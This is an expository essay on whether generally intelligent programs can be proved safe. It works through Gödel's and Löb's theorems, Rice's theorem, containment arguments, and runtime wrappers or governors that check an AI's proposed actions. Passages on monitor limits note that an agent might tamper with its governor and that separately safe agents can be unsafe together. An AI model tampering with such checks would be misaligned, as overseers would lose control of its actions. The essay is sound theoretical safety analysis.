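# Could no program be provably safe? Safety specifications, self-reference and agents that reason about themselves

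## Programs, specifications, proofs and the argument in outline

A computer program is provably safe if someone can derive, from stated axioms by stated rules, that it will never do what its designers have forbidden. This standard appeals to people who want more assurance about a powerful AI system than trial runs can give. Some critics argue from mathematical logic that no generally intelligent program can meet it. They say that such a program has to reason about itself, that a proof of its safety would have to certify that reasoning, and that theorems of Kurt Gödel (1931) and Martin Löb (1955) rule out any proof that certifies reasoning as strong as the proof's own. In their view, better engineering will not remove this limit.

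### What a proof about a program establishes

A specification is a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Take a controller for a tank that holds 100 litres and has no outlet:

```
level = 0
for each request r (a whole number, zero or more):
    if level + r <= 100 then level = level + r
```

The specification requires the level to be at most 100 after any finite list of requests. A tester checks this by running the program on some lists and looking at the level. However many lists she tries, infinitely many remain, and a program can fail only on those. Suppose a programmer adds a line that sets the level to 200 whenever r equals 48,611,723. The faulty version passes every test that leaves that number out.

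A proof covers all the lists at once. Before the first request the level is 0, which is at most 100. Now suppose the level is at most 100 after n requests. On the next request the program either adds r, which it does only when the sum is at most 100, or leaves the level unchanged, so the level is still at most 100. By induction the bound holds for every n and every list. For the faulty version, the second step of the proof fails at the added line, so anyone who attempted the proof would find the fault there.

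The proof is about the program as a mathematical object. Hähnle (2022), in *Program and Code*, reserves "program" for that object and uses "code" for the executable that creates signals on a device. Even if the proof is correct, the floor can flood because a valve sticks, a memory chip is damaged, or the specification is wrong, for instance if it gives the tank's capacity as 100 litres when it is 90.

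Testing is often good enough, but the post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* gives a reason for wanting something like proof when programs rewrite their own code, which is that the rewrites should not each add an independent chance of catastrophe. If each rewrite carried an independent risk of one in a thousand, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a thousand rewrites would be about 63 per cent. The post adds that rewriting happens, at least at first, inside a computer chip, which is highly deterministic and so better suited to proof than most environments.

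### Theories, consistency and soundness

Whether something counts as a proof should not depend on who reads it. Logicians secure this by fixing a theory, T for short: a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a computer can check line by line. The standard example, as Panu Raatikainen explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, is Peano arithmetic. It has axioms for zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, together with induction for every formula φ of its language:

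φ(0) ∧ ∀x[φ(x) → φ(x+1)] → ∀x φ(x)

The tank proof needs nothing more, once we code programs and lists of requests as numbers. T ⊢ φ means that T contains a proof of φ, or "T proves φ" for short, and T ⊬ φ means that it doesn't. Safe(e) is the arithmetical sentence that program number e meets the specification. Program e is provably safe in T if T ⊢ Safe(e), and the provable set is the set of all such programs. It depends on T as well as on the specification, since a stronger theory may prove more programs safe.

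A theory is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods. The difference doesn't matter for a specification like the tank's, because any overflow would occur in some finite run. T could prove that the overflow occurs by tracing that run step by step, so if T had also proved Safe(e), it would be inconsistent. But no finite run can show a violation of a specification such as "the program eventually answers every request", and a consistent but unsound T could prove a program correct that sometimes hangs forever.

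### Rice's theorem, and programs with access to their own text

No algorithm can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. This follows from a theorem that Rice published in 1953, which Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies directly to AI safety. Let f_x be the function that program x computes. It may be partial, meaning that on some inputs the program never finishes. Let P be a set of such functions that is neither empty nor the set of all of them, for example those whose output never exceeds 100. Then

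I_P = {x : f_x ∈ P} is undecidable,

which means that no algorithm returns a correct yes or no for every x. The theorem concerns what programs compute and does not extend to their wording. Gumbau Mezquita's example of a decidable property is that a machine's description has at most 100 states.

Rice's theorem does not rule out proofs about particular programs, such as the one just given for the tank controller. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, a reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge to a paper by Alfonseca and colleagues, makes the same distinction between checking an arbitrary program and reasoning about an individual one.

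A short proof of the theorem uses a program that can obtain its own text. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) relies on the same device and cites its general form, Kleene's recursion theorem, as a standard tool. Let A be any operation on a text. A program B takes the text of a program x, forms the description "x run on its own text", and applies A to that description. When B is run on its own text, it forms the description "B run on its own text", which describes the current run, and applies A to it. This involves no infinite regress, because B assembles the description from its input and does not contain a copy of itself.

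Suppose that some algorithm decides membership in P, and let g be a function in P and h a function outside it. We can then build a program d that obtains its own text, runs the algorithm on it, and computes h if the algorithm outputs "in P" and g if it outputs "not in P". Either output is wrong about d, so no such algorithm exists.

### The same construction for sentences

Gödel's device does for formulas what B does for programs. One first gives every formula a code number, written ⌜φ⌝. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* then needs only a few lines. Given any formula A(x), let B(x) be the formula stating that A holds of the sentence one gets by taking the formula with code x and putting the number x into it. B(x) has a code too; call it k. Let D be the sentence B(k). Taking the formula with code k and putting k into it yields B(k), which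 is D. So D is true exactly when A holds of the code of D, and T can prove this:

T ⊢ D ↔ A(⌜D⌝)

People often describe D as a sentence that "says of itself" that it has the property A. Raatikainen finds this description useful but easily misleading, because the construction gives only a provable equivalence, which guarantees that the two sides have the same truth value but not that they have the same meaning.

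### Gödel's two theorems

Provability is itself a matter of arithmetic, because a proof is a finite string of formulas and therefore has a code number. Let □φ be the arithmetical statement that T has a proof of φ. Applying the construction to "not provable" gives a sentence G with

T ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G.

If T proved G, then T would also prove □G, since a computer can check the proof and T can retrace the check. By the equivalence T would then prove ¬G as well, and would be inconsistent. Showing that T does not prove ¬G either took Gödel a slightly stronger assumption than consistency, which J. Barkley Rosser removed in 1936 by using a modified sentence. The result is the first incompleteness theorem:

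if T is consistent, there is a sentence G with T ⊬ G and T ⊬ ¬G.

Gödel's first incompleteness theorem does not show that any truth is unprovable in every theory, because a different theory can prove G, for example by taking it as an axiom. The theorem also does not apply to theories with too little arithmetic. The theory of addition without multiplication is complete (it proves or refutes every sentence of its language), and so is the standard first-order theory of the real numbers.

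The second theorem concerns consistency. Let ⊥ be a fixed contradiction such as 0 = 1. That T is consistent is then the sentence ¬□⊥, and

if T is consistent, T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

This requires a little more arithmetic than the first theorem does, and Peano arithmetic has more than enough. The theorem gives no reason to doubt that T is consistent, and it does not rule out a proof by other means. Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction over infinite ordinal numbers that Peano arithmetic cannot justify.

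### Reflection principles and Löb's theorem

Someone who relies on T wants more than consistency; she wants whatever T proves to be true. T cannot state this in a single sentence, because by a theorem of Alfred Tarski no formula of T's language picks out the true sentences of that language. The nearest substitute is a list with one entry for each sentence φ:

□φ → φ

This is the reflection principle: if φ is provable, then φ is true. With ⊥ in place of φ it amounts to the consistency of T, so Gödel's second theorem already excludes that entry. One might still hope that T proves most of the others. Löb settled which ones it does prove:

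if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

T therefore proves the reflection principle for exactly the sentences it already proves. If T is sound, all the entries on the list are still true, and a stronger theory can prove them.

The proof, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* presents it, uses three facts about □ that hold for Peano arithmetic and for similar theories:

- if T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ;
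- T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ);
- T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

Suppose T ⊢ □φ → φ. The diagonal construction gives a sentence B with T ⊢ B ↔ (□B → φ). From the first two facts, T ⊢ □B → (□□B → □φ). The third fact gives T ⊢ □B → □□B, so T ⊢ □B → □φ. Combining this with the supposition gives T ⊢ □B → φ. Since T proves that □B → φ is equivalent to B, T ⊢ B. Then T ⊢ □B by the first fact, and therefore T ⊢ φ.

These steps work the same way whether φ is an equation or a claim about what a machine will do next. Substituting ⊥ for φ gives Gödel's second theorem, which says that if T proved its own consistency (□⊥ → ⊥), it would also prove ⊥. T can also prove Löb's theorem about itself, in the form □(□φ → φ) → □φ.

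### The argument

Writers apply these results to AI in different ways. The following reconstruction draws on several of them and uses nobody's exact words.

1. A generally intelligent agent must reason about itself, including about whether its own reasoning is reliable.
2. A proof that such an agent is safe must therefore vouch for reasoning as strong as the proof's own.
3. No consistent theory can vouch for itself in this way.
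4. So no generally intelligent program is provably safe.

Here, vouching for reasoning in T means establishing the reflection principle for T, or at least the part that covers the sentences on which the agent acts.

Arguments for the first premise usually rest on self-improvement. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, pointed out that an agent that modifies itself and treats its future versions as an ordinary part of the environment may run into problems of self-reference. Gumbau Mezquita argues from generality itself that a system able to express general computable functions must contain Peano arithmetic, and with it the coding that makes self-reference possible. He calls recursive self-improvement "self-reference in motion". His conclusion resembles the fourth step but is about algorithms. He argues that no algorithm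 can certify that a system will stay safe while it keeps changing what it computes.

The second premise involves the reflection principle. Suppose an agent performs an action only after finding a proof in T that the action is harmless. Someone who wants to prove in T that this agent is safe cannot check its actions one by one, because she does not know which ones it will take. She has to argue that T proves any action the agent takes to be harmless, and that the action is therefore harmless. Writing H(a) for "action a is harmless", the last step is □H(a) → H(a), which she must take without having a proof of H(a). Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, calls an agent's inability to affirm the soundness of the system it reasons in "an unhappy but familiar phenomenon". He credits Yudkowsky and Herreshoff with noticing that this is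 a more serious problem when a machine may act only under precisely defined conditions.

Löb's theorem supports the third premise. *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) uses it this way, concluding that a system cannot establish unrestricted reflection for itself, but only reflection for sentences it can already prove.

Whether the argument succeeds depends on the answers to four questions. Does general intelligence require an agent to reason about its own reliability (step 1)? Does a safety proof have to pass through the agent's reasoning and be carried out in a theory no stronger than the agent's (step 2)? Would some form of self-trust weaker than the full reflection principle be enough (step 3)? Which programs and which specification does "provably safe" refer to (step 4)?

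## Which set is meant, and when it has members

The conclusion that no generally intelligent program is provably safe is a claim that some set of programs is empty. To judge it, one has to know which set. Take a theory T and a specification as before, and add a capability requirement, which is a demand that the program also achieve something, for instance that it answer a given list of questions correctly. Write Cap(e) for the sentence that program e meets this requirement. There are then four sets to keep apart:

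- the safe set, which contains e if Safe(e) is true;
- the provable set, which contains e if T ⊢ Safe(e);
- the capable safe set, which contains e if Safe(e) and Cap(e) are both true;
- the capable provable set, which contains e if T ⊢ Safe(e) ∧ Cap(e).

If T is sound, the provable set lies inside the safe set, and the capable provable set lies inside the capable safe set.

For most specifications the provable set has members, because a program that always does one harmless thing is easy to prove safe. CSER gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes. Jilk (2016), in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*, mentions an agent that outputs no actions. Adding duties to a specification's prohibitions makes little difference. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, imagines a gatekeeper who admits programs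 under three rules: a program must never perform a forbidden operation (here, opening a safe), it must publish the same report whichever of two secrets it receives, and it must eventually answer every request. A program that publishes nothing and immediately answers 0 to every request satisfies all three, since the last rule doesn't require answers to be good. The proof takes a few lines, and adding unused code to the program gives infinitely many more members of the provable set.

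Nobody would call this program intelligent, so the dispute must be about the capable provable set. That set could be empty because no capable program is safe, rather than because safety can't be proved. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, defines the set of intelligent machines that also have the other traits people want. He says he knows of no formal argument that this set has a member, but assumes that it does.

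### Safe programs without a proof

The provable set is smaller than the safe set. An algorithm can list the provable set by generating every proof in T and noting which programs are proved safe. Pérez-Acle proves that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that never open the safe. He takes an arbitrary computation and adds a final instruction that opens the safe, so the resulting program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever. An algorithm that listed exactly the safe programs could therefore be used to list exactly the computations that never stop, which is impossible by Turing's work on the halting problem (whether a given computation ever stops). The two sets therefore differ, and since a sound theory proves only safe programs safe, it must leave out some safe program.

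One of his examples uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The program goes through the even numbers and opens the safe if it finds a counterexample, so it is safe exactly when the conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, but T may contain a proof. Another program could search the proofs in T and open the safe if it finds a proof of a contradiction. If T is consistent, this program is safe, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem T cannot prove that it is.

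If we delete from either program the instruction that opens the safe, T proves the new program safe almost at once. Yet if the original was safe, it never ran that instruction, so the new program does exactly what the old one did. Two programs with the same behaviour can therefore differ in whether T can prove them safe, so membership in the provable set depends on a program's text as well as its behaviour. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the gatekeeper, and concluded that the obstruction comes from the designed programs and is not typical.

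### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem rules out an algorithm that sorts all programs into safe and unsafe ones. The critics need a different statement:

for every capable e, T ⊬ Safe(e).

Rice's theorem rules out any single algorithm that decides, for every program, whether its behavior has a given nontrivial property. It does not imply that no program can be proved safe.

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) give an argument of this kind that received wide press coverage. They suppose that an algorithm Harm(R, D) decides, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D harms humans. They then describe a program that runs an arbitrary computation in isolation and then calls a harmful routine. This program harms humans exactly when the computation halts, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. They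 define containment as a control strategy that blocks R when it would do harm and allows it otherwise, and conclude that no algorithm can achieve it.

CSER replied by analogy with mathematics, where Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every statement. Fox reads Rice's theorem the same way, and Alfonseca and colleagues themselves remark that the halting problem does not rule out correct predictions about some programs.

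They also assume that a superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and so can run any program, and that its input may contain any program. This assumption is meant to extend the result to the case that interests them. Fixing R then does not remove the difficulty, because an arbitrary program can still enter through the input D. CSER answers that one could build an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines, and that the problems people want solved are not arbitrary either.

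Even if the assumption is granted, the ability to run any program does not by itself make a program's safety unprovable. For example, an interpreter might run any program on any input but discard every outward operation that the simulated program attempts. It can simulate a universal machine, yet a short proof shows that it never performs a forbidden operation, because none of its own instructions performs one. If the interpreter instead passes the simulated operations on to the outside world, some inputs make it do harm, and T can prove this by tracing a single run. The interpreter as a whole is then provably unsafe, although no algorithm can decide which inputs cause harm.

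Franco and Gershenson (2026) make an argument with the same structure about AI agents in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They model an agent as a language model that repeatedly has a computer run programs and reads the results. They construct an agent that runs some program p on its input and, if p finishes, runs a dangerous program. For a suitable p, no algorithm can determine for every input whether the agent is safe on it. But this p finishes on some inputs, so the agent as a whole is unsafe. We can't conclude anything from this construction about an agent whose designers never let it run the dangerous program.

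Fox's second objection to Alfonseca and colleagues is that many desirable traits depend on more than what a program computes. Suppose that an intelligent machine must finish within some computable time limit. Any program that meets the limit can be slowed down until it misses it, without changing its outputs. Two programs can therefore compute the same function while only one meets the limit, so Rice's theorem does not apply. Fox makes a similar argument about secrecy. A machine might write classified text in its memory, where an observer of the memory could read it, and erase the text before producing a harmless output.

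This objection is correct but establishes less than the point about quantifiers. A set to which Rice's theorem does not apply may still be undecidable, as Fox acknowledges. For instance, no algorithm can recognise the programs that are safe and have an even number of characters, because adding a space gives any odd-length program an even length. Even when no algorithm can recognise the members of a set, T may prove, for many individual programs, that they belong to it.

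Alfonseca and colleagues do not expect such proofs to help. They argue that formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification) works only for highly restricted classes of programs and inputs, whereas a superintelligent machine would run on software written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. But a proof about one program does not require a restricted language, and the tank proof covered infinitely many inputs. The objection is stronger when applied to the amount of work proofs require. Jilk accepts that people could prove a particular agent safe by hand, but expects this to be very laborious. Developers would need a new proof after every change to the code, and for an agent that learns, the proof would have to allow for every possible history of inputs.

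### The wrapper

Designing a program so that the proof is easy avoids much of this work. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) start from a finite set of models proved to have the desired property and operations proved to preserve it. Every finite combination of these then also has the property, much as every theorem derived from true axioms is true. There are infinitely many such combinations, and an algorithm can list them.

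Melo and colleagues' main example of a preserved property is halting. One layer of an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes. If the input has exactly L bits, the network's safety is decidable, because one can in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check each output. For L = 300, that takes about 10^90 runs. Melo and colleagues also suggest that guaranteed halting makes other properties of a system decidable, but this holds only if the number of possible inputs is finite. For any computation, one can write a program that on input n runs the computation for n steps and misbehaves if the computation has stopped by then. This program halts on every input, but it is safe only if the computation never stops, which no algorithm can decide in general.

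A less demanding method is to check the network's output each time it runs. Melo and colleagues use a "judge" that returns true or false for each pair of input and output, and they substitute an approved dummy output whenever the judge returns false. Jilk had earlier proposed the same device for agents, calling it a "deontological governor" and placing it as the last step before the agent's commands reach its motors or other equipment. Let M be any program that proposes actions, and let the history h record all inputs and actions so far, including the latest input. The governor also needs a checker `allowed`, which always finishes and determines whether the rule permits an action after a given history; a function `default`, which supplies a permitted action; and a limit of N steps.

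```
after each new input, with history h:
    run M on h for at most N steps
    if M has proposed an action a, and allowed(h, a):
        do a
    otherwise:
        do default(h)
```

The proof that the whole program, W, is safe is an induction like the one for the tank. At the start W has done nothing, so it has not broken the rule. Suppose it has kept the rule up to some input. Its next action is either one that `allowed` has just approved or the default, which the rule permits by assumption. Either way, W has still kept the rule, so it always will. T can carry out this proof once it has proofs that the checker computes the rule correctly and that the default is always permitted.

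Nothing in the proof depends on M. M could be a neural network that nobody understands, or an agent that reasons about T and about its own reliability, and the same proof would cover every later version of it. In the second step of their argument, the critics claim that a safety proof must show that the agent's own reasoning is reliable. The proof for W does not have to show this, because W's safety does not depend on M being right about anything.

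If M was already safe, W also behaves exactly as M would have. Suppose that M, on its own, would always propose a permitted action within N steps. M and W start with the same history, and at each input M's action passes the check and W performs it. By induction, their histories are the same after every input. Computer scientists who study the monitoring of running programs ask for both properties. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) defines enforcement as "soundness", here meaning that the monitored program always keeps the rule, together with "transparency", meaning that the monitor doesn't change the behavior of a program that already keeps the rule. *Bidirectional Runtime Enforcement of First-Order Branching-Time Properties* (2022) points out that transparency is a fairly weak requirement, since it doesn't restrict what happens to programs that would break the rule. If M proposes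 a forbidden action every time, W only ever performs the default, so it is safe but useless.

If some capable program M is in fact safe, and the rule, the default and the time limit meet the conditions of the construction, then W is provably safe and just as capable as M. W belongs to the capable provable set if T can also prove that W is capable. If the requirement for capability is a finite list of tasks with checkable answers, T can prove this by tracing W's runs. If it covers infinitely many cases, T may have no proof, and there are some requirements that no program can be proved to meet. So anyone who argues that the set is empty has to rely on a requirement of that kind, deny that any capable program is safe, or deny that the conditions of the construction hold for the rules that matter.

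### What fails when a condition is missing

The rule has to be decidable, or no checker can compute it. This is a serious restriction for agents that write and run programs. Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it computes the same function as some dangerous program, known or unknown. By Rice's theorem, no checker can recognise all such programs. Jilk finds the same difficulty when the rule allows an agent to create only successors that will also keep the rule.

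A designer can then replace the rule with a stricter, decidable one, such as permitting only programs on an approved list. W remains provably safe but is no longer transparent, since it blocks some harmless actions. How much capability is lost depends on the task. Pérez-Acle distinguishes the programs that a gatekeeper must admit from those that it may admit. The gatekeeper does not need to classify every program if there is a checkable list that includes all the programs it must admit and no forbidden ones. Jilk's remedy for successors is to require each one to carry the same governor, though he notes that this limits the kinds of successor an agent can build, and that it may not be decidable whether a given series of actions installs a governor.

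Whether the wrapper avoids the logical difficulty depends on its rule. A more permissive rule would let the agent run any program that comes with a proof in T that the program is harmless. This rule is decidable, because a checker can verify the proof. But to prove in T that W never runs a harmful program, one must now show that every program T proves harmless is harmless. This is the reflection principle again, and by Löb's theorem T cannot prove it in general.

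Franco and Gershenson show that safety becomes decidable, but PSPACE-complete, when there are bounds on the agent's context, the values it handles and its running time. This makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and no known algorithm solves such problems quickly in all cases. For rules that judge only the first n steps of a program's run, Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must itself take nearly n steps on some programs.

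Without a permitted default, W has no permitted action to take when the check fails. Doing nothing is often acceptable for a program that answers questions, but switching off the engines is not an acceptable default for an aircraft in flight. Jilk proposes that, when there are finitely many actions, the governor look for a substitute by testing each one against the rule. This search succeeds whenever a permitted action exists, so the proof in T must show that one always does.

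If there is no time limit and M fails to finish, W never reaches the check. Formally, W has then broken no prohibition, but a pump that it switched on earlier may still be running. Melo and colleagues point out that a language model may never produce the marker that ends its text, which is why existing systems stop it after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly in an outer loop needs a limit on that loop as well. Any limit of N steps also reduces transparency, because W will replace the actions of a safe program that takes longer.

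The construction also assumes that W can stop every action the rule applies to. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) distinguishes actions that a monitor can block from those it can only observe, and a forbidden action that W can only observe will happen whatever the checker reports. Jilk adds that the rule must forbid the agent from tampering with the governor. The proof also covers only W's own actions, and Franco and Gershenson show that individually safe agents can produce unsafe behaviour together.

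Finally, a single action must be able to break the rule at a definite moment. According to *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018), a monitor that can only terminate a program can enforce only prohibitions of this kind, and researchers have widened the range with monitors that also suppress and insert actions. Even these monitors have trouble enforcing Pérez-Acle's secrecy rule, because it compares two runs of the program, and a monitor observing one run has no access to what the other would have published.

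### Rules that no program can keep

Some specifications make all four sets empty for reasons unrelated to Gödel's or Löb's theorems. Suppose the specification for the 100-litre tank limits its level and also requires the program to accept every request in full. If the first request is for 60 litres and the second for 50, accepting the second would bring the level to 110 litres, and refusing it would violate the second requirement. No action is then permitted, so no program meets the specification, and T can prove this.

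Jilk excludes such cases by defining when a set of rules is viable. Let G be the set of permitted histories. G is viable if the empty history belongs to it and if every permitted history can continue, in the sense that

for every history in G and every next input, there is an action that keeps the history in G.

This condition is right for W, which sees the input before it acts. It is too weak for Jilk's own model, in which the agent acts before the input arrives. For example, if each action must match the input that follows it, every input has a matching action, but no program can be sure of choosing it. Jilk's proof uses the stronger condition that some single action is permitted whichever input follows.

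Viability also excludes dead ends. A car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour one metre from a wall has not yet hit anything, but no action can prevent the collision. If the rule forbids only collisions, this history is permitted but has no permitted continuation, so the rule is not viable. A designer can repair the rule by also forbidding any speed from which the car cannot stop in the remaining distance, provided the wall does not appear without warning. Braking is then always available as the default.

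Not every rule can be repaired this way. Fox describes an autonomous bus carrying twenty schoolchildren that must, within a second, drive off a bluff, hit a cyclist or collide with a car full of elderly people. All three would break a rule against causing serious harm to anyone. Whoever writes the rule can rank the harms or restrict the specification to circumstances in which this choice does not arise, but with the restriction the proof guarantees less. Jilk thinks some computable set of rules might still leave an agent generally intelligent, but he does not show that one exists.

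## Capability requirements that no program can be proved to meet

When rules conflict, the capable provable set is empty because no program can follow them all. A capability requirement can empty the set in a less obvious way. Many programs may meet the requirement without T proving that any particular one does.

### A function that no provably total program computes

Call a program total if it halts on every input, and provably total if T proves that it does. An algorithm can list the provably total programs by going through the proofs in T, just as it can list the provable set. Let e₁, e₂, e₃, … be this list, where each program takes a whole number and outputs a whole number, and define

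d(n) = (the output of eₙ on input n) + 1.

Suppose T is sound. The argument then takes three steps.

1. The function d is computable and has a value for every n. To find d(n), search the proofs until the nth program turns up, run it on n and add one. The search ends because infinitely many programs are provably total. The run ends because T is sound, so eₙ really is total.
2. Suppose that some provably total program q computes d. Then q is on the list, say as e_k.
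3. Run q on k. Because q computes d, its output is one more than the output of e_k on k. But e_k is q, so this number would be one more than itself.

So no program for d is provably total. This failure is stronger than the one in the safe-opening examples, where deleting an instruction that never ran gave a provably safe program with the same behaviour. If the capability requirement is to compute d, infinitely many programs meet it but none can be proved to, so the capable provable set is empty whatever the safety specification.

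T comes close to proving that the program in step 1 is total. For each individual n, T proves that the program halts on n, because a trace of the run is a proof. T also proves that the search always finds an nth program, eₙ, together with a proof in T that eₙ halts on n. But T lacks the step from "T proves that eₙ halts on n" to "eₙ halts on n", which is the reflection principle for statements about halting. A stronger theory that includes this principle proves d total, but the same construction gives a new function that the stronger theory cannot prove total.

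### Why finishing differs from avoiding

The same construction gives no contradiction when applied to a prohibition. List the programs that T proves never open the safe, and let q run the nth of them on n and add one to the output. If q is itself on the list, as e_k, then q on input k calls itself on input k without end. It never produces an output, so no number has to equal itself plus one. A program that runs forever without opening the safe satisfies the prohibition, though it would fail a requirement to finish.

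The wrapper from the previous section enforces a checkable prohibition without changing the outputs of a program that was already safe. A timer can similarly enforce the requirement that a program always finish. If the program is still running after b(n) steps on input n, the timer stops it and outputs 0. If b is provably total, so is the program with the timer. If the original program never needs more than b(n) steps, the timer doesn't change its outputs.

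No such b exists for d, because the timed program would then be a provably total program for d. Every program for d must therefore exceed every provably total time limit on infinitely many inputs, since a programmer could store a finite number of exceptions in a table. These limits include 2^n, 2^(2^n) and the tower of n twos, each the exponent of the one before, because Peano arithmetic proves that all three functions are total. Conversely, any program that always finishes within a provably total limit has a provably total equivalent, namely itself with a timer. So rewriting fails to restore provable totality only for computations that are far too long to be useful.

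A timer ensures that a program gives an answer, but the answer may be wrong. The wrapper's default action satisfies the prohibition, but a default answer of 0 is wrong for most questions. It can therefore be hard to prove that a program meets a requirement to achieve something, even if the program finishes quickly.

### Predictors that no one can prove powerful

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a similar theorem about prediction, which is a more natural requirement than computing d. Legg's predictors are total programs that read the first k bits of an infinite sequence and output a guess at the next bit. He puts no limit on their time, memory or data. A predictor learns the sequence if all its guesses are correct from some point on, whether or not anyone knows when that point comes. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length in bits of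 the shortest program that generates it. Let P_n be the set of predictors that learn every sequence of complexity at most n.

Every predictor p guesses every bit of some sequence wrong. The first bit of this sequence is the opposite of p's first guess, the second bit is the opposite of p's guess after seeing the first, and so on. A program that contains p and reverses each guess generates this sequence, so the complexity of the sequence exceeds that of p by at most a constant c.

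Powerful predictors are therefore complex. If p belongs to P_n, it learns every sequence of complexity up to n, so the sequence it fails to learn has complexity above n. The shortest program for p must then be longer than n − c bits.

Such predictors exist. Among the finitely many programs of at most n bits, let h be the number that generate infinite sequences. To guess bit k + 1, the predictor runs all these programs in parallel until h of them have produced k + 1 bits. It then copies the last bit from one whose first k bits match the bits seen so far. Once k is large enough, only the h programs with infinite output produce k + 1 bits, and their first k bits distinguish different sequences, so the guesses are correct from then on. The predictor's text has to contain n and h, and Legg shows that little more than n bits suffice.

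This construction doesn't show how to write the predictor, because no algorithm computes h from n. If one did, a short program could build a member of P_n for any n, and members of P_n are never that simple. Guessing h isn't safe either, because if the guess is even one too high, the predictor eventually gets stuck waiting for output that never comes.

Legg's last step uses a program that, for a fixed n, searches the proofs in T until it finds one ending in a statement of the form "p belongs to P_n", then outputs p. Suppose the axioms and rules of T and the instructions for the search take 10,000 bits, and n is one million. A standard code for n takes about 30 bits, so the whole program takes about 10,030. If it finds a proof and T is sound, p learns every sequence of complexity up to one million. But adding 1,000 bits of instructions for running p and reversing its guesses gives a program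 of about 11,030 bits that generates a sequence on which p is always wrong. Since p should have learned any sequence generated by a program of this length, T contains no such proof if it is sound.

With these figures, the contradiction arises for every n above a threshold of a little over 11,000. Legg estimates that the threshold would be about 1,000 bits for reasonable choices of theory and machine. Above the threshold, P_n still has infinitely many members, but T cannot prove that any particular one belongs to it.

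Legg states the theorem for any consistent theory, but his proof assumes that p really belongs to P_n, which requires T to be sound. Consistency is enough if T contains the arithmetic needed to carry out the argument. T can then verify the searcher's run and prove that p's description is too short for p to belong to P_n. If T also proved that p belongs to P_n, it would be inconsistent.

Despite the theorem, some complex programs can be proved safe. If a programmer adds a comment of a million random characters to the tank controller, its text becomes extremely complex, but the old proof of safety still works. The searcher leads to a contradiction only because every member of P_n is complex, so no short program can output one. Simple programs can meet most safety specifications, and a search for provably safe programs finds them without difficulty.

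The same distinction matters for a recent result about AI policies. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues that every fixed sound verifier has a complexity threshold above which it cannot certify policy-compliant instances. Such a threshold has to depend on the policy. If a policy requires only that a string begin with 0, a verifier can certify compliant strings of any complexity by reading one bit. Hasan also recommends systems that carry proofs of correctness for individual instances, which would make little sense if complexity alone made an instance impossible to certify.

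Legg concludes from his theorem that mathematics cannot discover extremely powerful predictors and that work on them must become mainly experimental. He extends this to agents that learn from rewards, because they have to predict which actions will bring rewards. The conclusion follows for predictors as general as the members of P_n, in the sense that no proof in T will identify one. But T may still prove that a predictor learns some narrower class of sequences, and that class may contain everything anyone wants to predict.

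### Legg's sketch about Friendly AI

In the same year, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed designing an AI that people could prove friendly toward humans, even as it kept changing. Legg replied on his blog in September 2006 with a post called "Unprovability of Friendly AI". Hibbard writes in *Adversarial Sequence Prediction* that Legg proved it impossible to prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky answered that he wanted to prove only that the AI would keep its friendly intentions. According to a 2016 post on the blog Nintil, however, Legg had a sketch of a proof that in the end "wasn't solid". The theorem about predictors does not depend on that sketch.

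Hibbard sides with Legg against Yudkowsky. He argues that intentions need a physical implementation, so proving a constraint on them requires proving that the AI can enforce a constraint on part of the physical world. This is true of any guarantee that includes the hardware, even one for the tank controller, regardless of how intelligent the program is. But a proof about the program as a mathematical object doesn't require a theorem about what the program can achieve in the world.

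A commenter on Nintil, jsevillamol, reconstructs the argument against Friendly AI from an outline of it. A proof that an AI is both powerful and safe would also prove that it is powerful, and Gödelian limits rule that out. In the notation used here,

if T ⊢ Safe(e) ∧ Cap(e), then T ⊢ Cap(e).

If Cap(e) requires e to belong to P_n, with n above Legg's threshold, this shows that the capable provable set is empty. But the argument does not depend on what Safe(e) means, so the set would still be empty if we replaced Safe(e) with the claim that the text of e contains a semicolon.

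The commenter's reply is to take the AI's power as given and prove

T ⊢ Cap(e) → Safe(e).

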